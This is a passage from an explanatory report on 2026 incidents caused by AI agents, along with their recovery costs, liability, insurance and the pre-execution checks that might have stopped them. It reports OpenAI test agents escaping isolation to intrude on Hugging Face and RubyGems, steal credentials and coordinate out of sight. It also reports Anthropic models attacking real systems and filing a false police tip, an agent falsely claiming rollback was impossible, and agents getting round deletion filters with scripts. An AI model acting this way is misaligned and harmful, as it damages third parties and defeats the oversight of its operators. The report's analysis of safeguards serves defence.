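Coding agents have also pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories. Deleting a screenshot from the latest version of a project leaves it in the project's history, where anyone can still open it. The owner has to rewrite the history or take the repository offline, and neither step affects copies others have already downloaded.

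If the screenshot shows a token, the owner can replace the token, which makes the old one useless even to someone who keeps the picture, but if it shows a customer's records, the owner can only tell the customer. Programs that search code for leaked tokens generally scan text, so a person may have to check the images one by one.

Replacing a token is sensible even if the picture was public for only a few minutes, because people and programs search for exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its own agents found credentials on the public internet and used them to enter accounts on several services.

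### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents were taking an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the test's answers.

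OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs two weeks earlier. The dates in this table come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
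| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test again |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
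| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within two to five days, while OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents were responsible. The intrusion began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekends had been a weak point.

Hugging Face did most of its emergency work without knowing who the attacker was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how teams worked around the clock to close the flaws, rebuild compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials, then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work on to people who had nothing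 to do with the incident.

The investigators had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own machines. The company says the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

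The largest known piece of repair work was rebuilding roughly a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean images, which are standard copies of a system that nobody has tampered with. Rob T. Lee reports this in an article for SANS, a security training organization. He co-wrote a post-mortem that draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team. The agents had left code from their test on many machines, and staff could not distinguish it from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so replacing a machine was safer than trying to prove it was clean.

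Rebuilding the machines could not undo the agents' copying of data. Lee wrote in late July that, according to Hugging Face, no user data had been taken. But OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account and four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face may have meant only personal data, or the investigators may not yet have known about the file. In either case, a company's reports about stolen data in the first weeks may need correcting later.

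#### OpenAI's response and its cost

OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems. On 20 July, its responders stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on an internal service. They began a full rebuild of the compromised part of the research systems. Five days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the intrusion. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks, which may refer to this halt or a broader one.

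By 28 July OpenAI had also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and a few more in other tests. It was contacting the services directly and had seen no sign of wider damage to them.

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. According to an AI-generated summary on a golf company's website, Performance Golf's *OpenAI faces significant costs and scrutiny following Hugging Face hacking incident* (2026), the investigation used three million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and cost $4 million to $15 million. That is $1.33 to $5 per GPU-hour, which is a believable price, but the source is weak. The figure leaves out salaries, lawyers, outside investigators and delayed research.

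Hugging Face's disclosure gives no cost. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and for the full records of what the agents had done. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, and the request was not a lawsuit (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is therefore not an estimate of the company's losses. As of 27 July, OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

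Unusually, outsiders also examined what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, a short time for an incident this complicated. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes the agents coordinating the attack through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

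OpenAI also changed how it monitors its agents. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects staff who are paged about a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made that judgement. The pausing rule may matter more, because in June an alert reached the responders but the test continued.

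### Attacks that took months to trace

On 12 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, someone attacked RubyGems, a public collection of packages for the Ruby programming language. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team wrote that hundreds of packages were involved and that the team had been responding to the attack for hours. RubyGems temporarily stopped accepting new users. In September, outside researchers concluded that the attacker was very probably a group of OpenAI's agents (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

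Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the evidence (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). So for four months, the RubyGems team could not ask the operator what its agents had done. The agents had also tried to steal credentials, and Willison notes that it is unclear whether they succeeded.

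Also in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts on Hugging Face and were probing the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event in its incident report, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity went further than the report described. These researchers found no sign that the probing had led to a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found a connection to the July intrusion.

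Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion by catching the probing in May. That is possible, but it depends on how OpenAI would have responded. When OpenAI detected suspicious activity in late June, it let the test continue. When it detected suspicious activity again in early July, it resumed testing two days later.

### Anthropic's tests on real systems

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

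Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, so it had evidently not recognized them at the time. Its first review covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By 9 September the company had disclosed four incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

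Anthropic says it notified every affected organization. Each then presumably had to check its own systems, although it had not made the mistake. They also depended on Anthropic having kept and searched the transcripts. A company whose website an agent has briefly entered may find out only if the agent's operator tells it.

In its September assessment, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, because they never strayed from the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. Correcting the instructions might not have prevented the attacks, however. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still attacked.

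Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for the company's tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests for escapes. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used.

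#### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably wasted little of the detectives' time. But if they had believed it, they could have spent those two months questioning an innocent person or neglecting a better lead, and Anthropic's correction could not have restored the lost time.

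Anthropic described the impact of these incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Many people use agents to search the web and fill in forms, so Anthropic still needs to test those skills. To do that offline, it needs stored or imitation websites, which somebody has to build and keep up to date. An imitation site may also fail to reproduce the conditions that led a model to do something harmful on a real one.

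## What recovery cost and who paid for it

Few of the people hit by these incidents have published a total bill, and some of the sums in the press are not costs, such as the $100 million that Hugging Face's chief executive asked of OpenAI. An estimate of the real cost has to add up several parts:

cost of an incident = (hours of downtime × cost per hour) + repair labour + rebuilding lost data + losses to third parties + lasting spending on new safeguards

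The cost of rebuilding data grows with the recovery point gap. Third parties are customers, students and anyone else outside the organization that suffered the damage. The cost per hour should include only the organization's own losses, such as missed sales, so that its customers' losses aren't counted twice. A refund moves money between parties without changing the total.

The cost of an hour of downtime varies greatly. Amazon lost an estimated 6.3 million orders in nearly six hours, or more than a million an hour, during its retail outage of 5 March 2026, which had no known link to AI. A site that sells nothing may lose no revenue in a whole day of downtime, and most of its costs will be labour.

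### The bill for DataTalks.Club

Grigorev's postmortem has enough detail to fill in much of the formula, though he puts hardly any of it in money.

| Part of the cost | What Grigorev states | What follows from it | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Deletion at about 11 p.m., site back at about 10 p.m. the next day | About 23 hours | The cost of an hour offline |
| Repair labour | A call of 40 to 60 minutes with AWS, then work on servers and safeguards during the day | About three hours of his night, plus part of the next day | His total hours, and those of AWS's staff |
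| Rebuilding lost data | A snapshot every night at 2 a.m. | Up to 21 hours of data at risk | Whether any of it was missing |
| Losses to third parties | Students were working through the final modules of a course | They could not use the platform for about a day | Whether this harmed anyone |
| New safeguards | About 10% more on the AWS bill | A lasting monthly cost | The size of the bill |

The 21 hours probably account for only a small share of the student answers. The restored table of answers had 1,943,200 rows, collected over two and a half years, or about 2,100 a day. At that average rate, 21 hours would come to about 1,900 answers, or 0.1% of the total. Students tend to submit work just before a deadline, so the real number could be several times higher or close to zero. Grigorev doesn't give a row count from just before the deletion, which would show the real number.

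The support plan is the clearest lasting cost. It costs more than the $5 to $10 a month that Grigorev had hoped to save by sharing one Terraform project, unless his AWS bill is below $100 a month. The nightly restore test costs less than one might expect, because the program stops the test database after checking it and he then pays only for storage. The platform already needed an independent backup, which he had put off paying for, so some of this spending is not really a cost of the accident.

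### The incidents side by side

The table below adds two cases to those already described. One is an oversized cloud database that Al Hasan and Biswas found among their bug reports. The other is a human mistake made before coding agents existed at GitLab, which runs a service where programmers store and share code. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the mistake in detail.

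| Incident | Time to destroy | Time to notice | Time to restore | Data finally lost | Who held the surviving copy | Money stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Not stated | Minutes | About 23 hours | None reported | AWS | 10% more on the AWS bill |
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | About 2 days | None, according to Abdelwahab | Railway | None |
| SaaStr | Not stated | Not stated | At most about 5 days | None reported | Replit | A refund of unstated size |
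| Davidov's photographs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | Apple | None |
| Baude's lecture notes | Not stated | By the end of lunch | About 2 days at most | None | Dropbox | None |
| Kiro outage at Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | 13 hours | None reported | Not stated | None |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents inside for up to 3 days | 2 to 5 days | Not stated | None reported, but agents copied private files | Not applicable | $4 million to $15 million for OpenAI's investigation, from a weak source |
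| Lobstar Wilde | A single transfer | Not stated | Never | 52.4 million tokens | Nobody | About $250,000 at market price |
| Oversized Azure database | Not applicable | 6 months | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | $2,400 |
| GitLab, 2017 (no AI) | Not stated | Before the deletion finished | About 18 hours | About 6 hours of changes | GitLab, on its staging system | None |

In all three cases where an agent deleted a production database, a usable copy or rollback existed from the start. The owners either did not know about it or had heard that it did not exist, so they spent much of the recovery searching and waiting. About 90 minutes after the deletion, Grigorev learned that AWS had a snapshot, and then waited more than 21 hours for access to it.

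At PocketOS, the repair was an even smaller part of the delay. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the whole recovery at two days. The restoration itself took 30 minutes, about 1% of that time. The rental firms' losses depended on how long Railway took to find the backup, and would have been much the same if the deletion had taken minutes instead of seconds.

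Lemkin did not need to wait for a vendor. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive said restoring a backup took one click, but Lemkin had at first believed the agent's false claim about rollback.

Three cases are too few to conclude that a hidden copy usually exists. Some people, such as Rowe with the overwritten PDF, had no copy to find. Owners with a tested backup can restore it and have little reason to write about it.

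### Slow costs

People usually notice a missing database quickly because something stops working, but an agent can waste money for months without breaking anything. In one case, a developer told Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created unnecessary duplicates of other resources. It gave no warning, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. The environment should have cost about $30.

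The formula above leaves out these losses because it only covers cases where somebody has to restore something. When an agent buys or pays for things, the main cost is whatever it spends before someone notices. Here the agent spent about $400 a month, so a developer who checked the charges after one month could have avoided five-sixths of the bill.

Most of the 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed did less visible harm. They found system degradation in 411 cases, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48. These add up to more than 547 because some failures had several consequences. In a further 18 cases, users lost a feature that had worked before.

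For many of these failures, the main cost was probably a developer's time. The developer whose live web service would not start after Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its configuration reported several hours of debugging and an emergency rollback. In another case, an agent spent an eight-hour session deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that did not work. The user counted 23 days of development as compromised. Redoing all of that work at a hypothetical $400 a day would cost $9,200, nearly four times the Azure bill. Such a loss is easy to leave out of the accounts because nobody sends an invoice for it.

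The count of 48 financial losses needs some caution. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute these losses mainly to agents that set up more computing resources than the task needs, but they gave that label to only two of the 547 failures, so most of the 48 must have had some other cause.

### GitLab's deletion in 2017

On the evening of 31 January 2017, GitLab engineers were trying to repair the process that keeps a second database server identical to the main one. One of them meant to empty the data folder on the second server but ran the command on the main server instead. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing the mistake, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

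The team then discovered that its regular backups did not exist. The backup program was too old for GitLab's version of the database and had been failing. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them. Staff had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers either, because they assumed the other backups were sufficient.

GitLab avoided a larger loss by luck. At 17:20 UTC, about six hours before the deletion, an engineer had copied the production database to staging to test something with recent data. The previous automatic copy was almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost the records of at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts. It kept the code on separate servers, so it could recreate some of the projects in a basic form.

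The GitLab incident has much in common with the agent incidents. The engineer acted on the wrong target, which is also the most common cause in the ROGUE-AI catalog. Nobody had tested the backups, and the copy that saved the data was not meant for recovery. GitLab was offline for almost as long as DataTalks.Club, and it permanently lost more data than DataTalks.Club, PocketOS or SaaStr reported losing. Once the data was gone, the cost depended on the backups, regardless of whether a person or an agent had deleted it. However, GitLab is only one case, and a famous one, so a proper comparison would need records of many ordinary human deletions, including those repaired within minutes.

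#### Cost per incident or number of incidents

An agent can still make an incident more expensive. If it reports its own mistakes badly, as Lemkin's agent did, people may spend longer working out what happened. GitLab's engineer noticed the error, stopped the command, and could tell colleagues what had happened. AI can also make repairs cheaper, as it did when Hugging Face used AI to analyze its attack logs.

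How much a credential can access also matters, whether a person or an agent uses it. The GitLab engineer's command emptied a folder on one machine and could not affect the copy on staging, while the request at PocketOS also made the ordinary backups unavailable. A person can send the same kind of request, as another Railway customer had done by mistake.

Agents probably have a larger effect on how many incidents there are, because they carry out a growing number of tasks. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, try to measure this with one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350%, to 4.5 times the previous year's level. Over two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold:

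incidents per unit of use: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, a fall of about 80%

According to these figures, AI became much safer to use, but there were still four times as many incidents to pay for. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The index also combines many kinds of misuse and harmful output, so it is a poor guide to accidental deletions.

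They also argue that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 a typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 Google was facing a lawsuit over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost a solar company, Wolf River Electric, tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This trend is plausible, because people now trust AI with more important work. But the largest loss would tend to rise with the number of incidents even if the typical loss stayed the same, just as the tallest of 400 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100. Neither example involves an agent damaging a system, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a deletion.

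### Who paid

In most of these cases, the money and work needed for recovery came from the owner of the data and the owner's customers. Grigorev bought the support plan and did much of the repair himself. The rental firms that used PocketOS spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings, although they had no part in choosing the agent or the hosting company. Crane wrote that weekend that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. By the following Wednesday, Railway's chief executive had told Leib that Railway was working with Crane on improvements to its platform. Neither man mentioned compensation in his comments to Leib.

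Replit offered Lemkin a refund and, according to NDTV, a postmortem. But a refund is based on what the customer paid for the tool rather than on the damage, so a customer with a small subscription could lose a database worth far more than the refund.

Software vendors commonly limit their liability in their contracts to the fees a customer has recently paid, and exclude claims for lost data or lost profits. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for a coding agent under a contract that limits liability to twelve months' fees. If the agent causes $50,000 of damage, the company could recover at most $1,200 from the vendor, even if the vendor was at fault. Terms differ between vendors, and a court may refuse to enforce a limit in some circumstances.

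A rental firm's contract is presumably with PocketOS, not with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic, so the firm would normally bring any claim against PocketOS. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from its own suppliers, within any limits in its contracts with them. The Air Canada case suggests that a business cannot easily avoid such claims by blaming its AI. According to Trout and colleagues, the airline was held liable for its chatbot's statement and had to honour the discount.

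By contrast, no agreement covered the actions of OpenAI's agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems. A liability limit in OpenAI's contracts with its customers would not obviously protect OpenAI against a claim from Hugging Face. Even so, Hugging Face had to make emergency repairs before it knew whom to ask for payment.

### Insurance

An insurance policy can cover a company's own losses, such as the cost of restoring a deleted database, or its liability to others, such as customers who lost bookings. Most insurers wrote their policies without AI agents in mind. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to Trout and colleagues.

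After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, a company would probably look first to its cyber insurance, but it is uncertain whether the policy would pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written on the assumption that there is an intruder. There was none at PocketOS, where the agent used a valid token that belonged to the company. An insurer could argue that nobody gained unauthorized access, while the company could reply that it had never authorized the agent to use that token or delete anything.

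*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes many disputes of this kind. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and classes cover as silent where a claim would depend on contested wording, such as whether an attack that manipulates a model through text counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The law firm Jones Day (2026), which writes for policyholders, is more hopeful, noting that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruptions that involve AI. Most cases will probably depend on the exact wording of the policy.

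Even a successful claim may pay little, because cyber policies often have a separate, lower limit for AI. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cover that might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim.

#### Exclusions

Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the exclusion applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. In July Carrier Management (2026) reported that insurers were still deciding whether to use such exclusions, and that it might not be clear how many had done so until policies came up for renewal.

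This exclusion probably matters less to a company like PocketOS than the publicity suggests. General liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people, so it would not normally pay to restore the company's own database, and a rental firm's missing bookings may not count as property damage. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers liability for faults in a company's technology products or services, is more relevant to the rental firms' claims. Fenwick reports that some insurers are excluding AI-related errors from these policies too, and considers cyber insurance the most stable cover for now.

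Insurers have particular reason to fear many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. If an update to one of these models made agents more likely to delete the wrong database, thousands of companies could suffer losses in the same week, and some might find that their insurers had excluded that kind of event.

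#### New policies and the missing data

Companies can also buy insurance written specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Those limits would be more than enough for a small company's deleted database, if the policy covers that kind of loss. Leung and colleagues caution that their classification relies on insurers' public descriptions of their products, and that a stricter reading of contracts would find much less coverage.

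There is little evidence yet on how claims turn out. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The survey was not limited to accidents caused by agents, and the share fully covered could be quite different for those.

As insurers settle claims, they will collect the cost figures that Kumar and colleagues found too scarce to analyze. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share this information, as US malpractice insurers did for anaesthetists. Researchers used those confidential claims records to develop safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid premiums 15–25% lower. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in a larger market, but sharing the data could also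 help people who never buy a policy. He and his colleagues expect that, by default, insurers will keep their data private, because a company that can price a new risk better than its rivals can earn more.

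## Which checks before execution would have stopped each incident

A check before execution can prevent damage that insurance can only pay for afterward. But the text of a harmful command often looks harmless, as it did at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, so it matters whether a check relies on someone understanding the command. A narrow credential blocks a command outside its scope even if nobody understands it, while an approval prompt blocks it only if the reviewer can tell what the command will do.

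### Narrow credentials and separate accounts

An access token with narrow permissions limits an agent at any hour without anyone having to watch it, but whoever creates the token has to predict what access the task will require.

A staging token would have stopped the PocketOS agent only if the agent could not find one with broader access elsewhere on the machine. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's credential in a table that agents could read. Their agents, which ran on small models, used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had denied them a request. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Removing spare tokens from the machine is therefore as important as restricting the one the agent uses.

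An agent with narrow permissions can still do some damage. Kaya and colleagues limited their agents' access mostly by following the database vendors' instructions. These permissions usually prevented agents from deleting a whole table but still let them delete rows. Ordinary applications need to delete rows, but an agent with the same permission can delete every row.

Some teams keep production in a separate cloud account, where credentials from the development account don't work. Grigorev told Rootly that he would do this if he had a team for each service, because it would make a deletion like his technically impossible. The separation fails if someone leaves a production credential in a development folder.

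Separating the development and production databases would nearly rule out a repeat of the SaaStr deletion, though Replit's chief executive said it would prevent one "categorically", as SFist reported. According to Replit's documentation, the separation takes effect when the user publishes the app. Any real records collected before then are still in the development database, where the agent can delete them.

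### Deletion protection

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both AWS and Terraform after his accident. This check requires little knowledge, because the owner only has to decide which resources matter and mark them in advance.

Grigorev admits in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that someone could switch the protection off, but he expects the extra step to prevent accidents. It probably would with a person, who would stop and wonder why the provider had refused, but an agent may treat the refusal as another error to fix. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes an agent that was asked to add one field to a database and dropped 87 tables. A configuration file pointed at production, and the tool's warning about data loss included the option that skips the warning.

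The setting also protects only the resource as a whole. A protected database still accepts a command to empty the tables inside it.

### Command filters and sandboxes

A command filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns. An allowlist names the commands that may run without approval, and a denylist names those that may not. An agent can get around a filter because many different commands have the same effect. Grigorev recalled a post about OpenAI's Codex in which the agent, blocked by a filter from running `rm -rf`, wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead.

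*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77, the agent could use a shell command to get around a rule that covered only the harness's own file tools. In 52, a filter checked the command's text but missed its effect.

Users also weaken their own allowlists. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of the rules allowed any command starting with `python` or `node`. These programs run whatever code the agent gives them, so such a rule allows almost everything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

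A classifier is harder to evade than a pattern because it can consider a script's contents as well as its name. The one in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the output of earlier commands from it so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the decision. As a result, the classifier could not have checked which servers Grigorev's state file listed. Anthropic has since started to supply one fact of this kind, telling the classifier whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a Git command that could discard it.

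A sandbox handles disguised deletions better than a filter, but it needs a correct list of the files and network addresses the task requires. If the list is too short, tests and builds fail, and the harness may offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Of the six coding agents they compared, only Codex and Cursor enabled a sandbox by default, and both could fall back to running without it.

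A sandbox doesn't protect files the agent is allowed to change, so it doesn't help if the list of those files is too long. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Cowork's isolation limits where its code runs, not what Claude reads or does through folders and apps the user has connected. Isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

### Lists of consequences and checks of the target

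Software can list the consequences of some commands in advance. `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed Grigorev's database, network and servers by name. But such a list helps only if someone can read it before the command runs. By the time Grigorev noticed that an earlier plan was far too long, the agent was already applying it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record an objection without blocking the command, from a gate, which can block it. Terraform users can create a gate by saving a plan to a file, reading it, and then applying that file. Terraform rejects the saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made. This would have mattered in Grigorev's case, because his state file changed.

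According to Abdelwahab, Railway can also collect changes to a project into a list for the user to review before they take effect. But the PocketOS agent bypassed this review by calling the API directly.

A target check is narrower and can work without a person. Software compares the agent's assumption about the target with the target's actual state, and stops the command if they differ. For example, `rmdir` deletes a folder only if it is empty. If Cowork's script had used it on the supposedly empty folder on Davidov's wife's desktop, the command would have failed and the photographs would have survived.

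The check has to cover every item. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a test of a guard for agents, in which an agent was removing unused email addresses. After the agent had deleted one address, the guard flagged its attempt to delete another, because nothing showed that anyone had checked whether that second address was still in use.

Crane suggested that Railway should make callers type a volume's name before deleting it. This protects a person who clicks the wrong button, but an agent can look up the name and fill in the field. Requiring callers to name the environment would have worked better. By its own account, the PocketOS agent thought the deletion would affect only staging, so it would presumably have entered "staging". Railway could have checked that against its own records and refused the deletion.

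### Approval, and people who approve without reading

A person can in principle catch what software misses. When Wang and colleagues recreated incidents and required the user to confirm the action, they observed no harm. But confirmation only helps if the user refuses when they should, and many people approve without looking closely, as most of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. So developers who review code carefully may still approve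 a destructive command without close review.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also see more approval prompts, although the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately.

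Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may also reflect habit or pressure to deliver. Prompts also often contain too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Even a patient reader learns little from `python3 setup.py`, an example from Zhong and colleagues, because the risk is in the script, not the command.

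People review an agent's work more critically when they have a plan or a diff to read. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the written plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of that gap must come from disagreements about design rather than safety. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

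Amazon now requires peer review for access to production. A second person may notice a mistake that the first missed, but a reviewer who sees only the same command has no more information than the first person. Many of the people in these incidents also had no colleague to ask. Grigorev knew of Atlantis, a tool that lets changes to production run only through a shared review process, but thought it overkill to submit changes and then approve them himself.

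### The incidents against the checks

The table assumes that each check was in place and configured for the task. "Yes" means the check would very probably have stopped the damage. "Attention" means it would have helped only if a person or the agent had taken the warning seriously. "No" means it would not have helped. "Narrow credential" means the agent could find no token beyond what its task required. "Second person" means a colleague who sees the command but no list of its effects. The home folder is the one Claude Code deleted from a Mac in December 2025.

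| Incident | Narrow credential | Separate production account | Deletion protection | Target check | List of effects | Second person | Allowlist | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | Yes | Attention | Yes | Attention | No | Attention | No |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Attention | Yes | Attention | Attention | No | No |
| SaaStr | No | Yes | No | Yes | Attention | Attention | No | No |
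| Kiro outage | Yes | No | Attention | No | Attention | Attention | Attention | No |
| iCloud documents | No | No | No | Attention | No | No | No | No |
| Davidov's photographs | No | No | No | Yes | Attention | No | No | No |
| Yue's mailbox | Yes | No | No | No | Attention | Attention | Yes | No |
| Home folder | No | No | No | Yes | Attention | Attention | No | Yes |
| Lobstar Wilde | Yes | No | No | Yes | Attention | Attention | No | No |

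Several of these verdicts are debatable.

In the DataTalks.Club incident, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform destroy` without a list of its consequences, even though he teaches Terraform. A second reviewer shown the same words would probably have agreed, since neither of them would have known about the state file. An allowlist that left out the command would have made the agent ask Grigorev, but he would probably have said yes.

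**DataTalks.Club and deletion protection.** Deletion protection would have made AWS refuse to delete the database, but whether that stopped the agent would have depended on how the protection was set. The agent was cleaning up duplicates that Terraform had made from the same description as the originals. If that description turned protection on, any duplicate database would have had it too, and the agent would have expected to turn it off during the cleanup. Protection that Grigorev had set by hand on the original alone would have been a much better warning.

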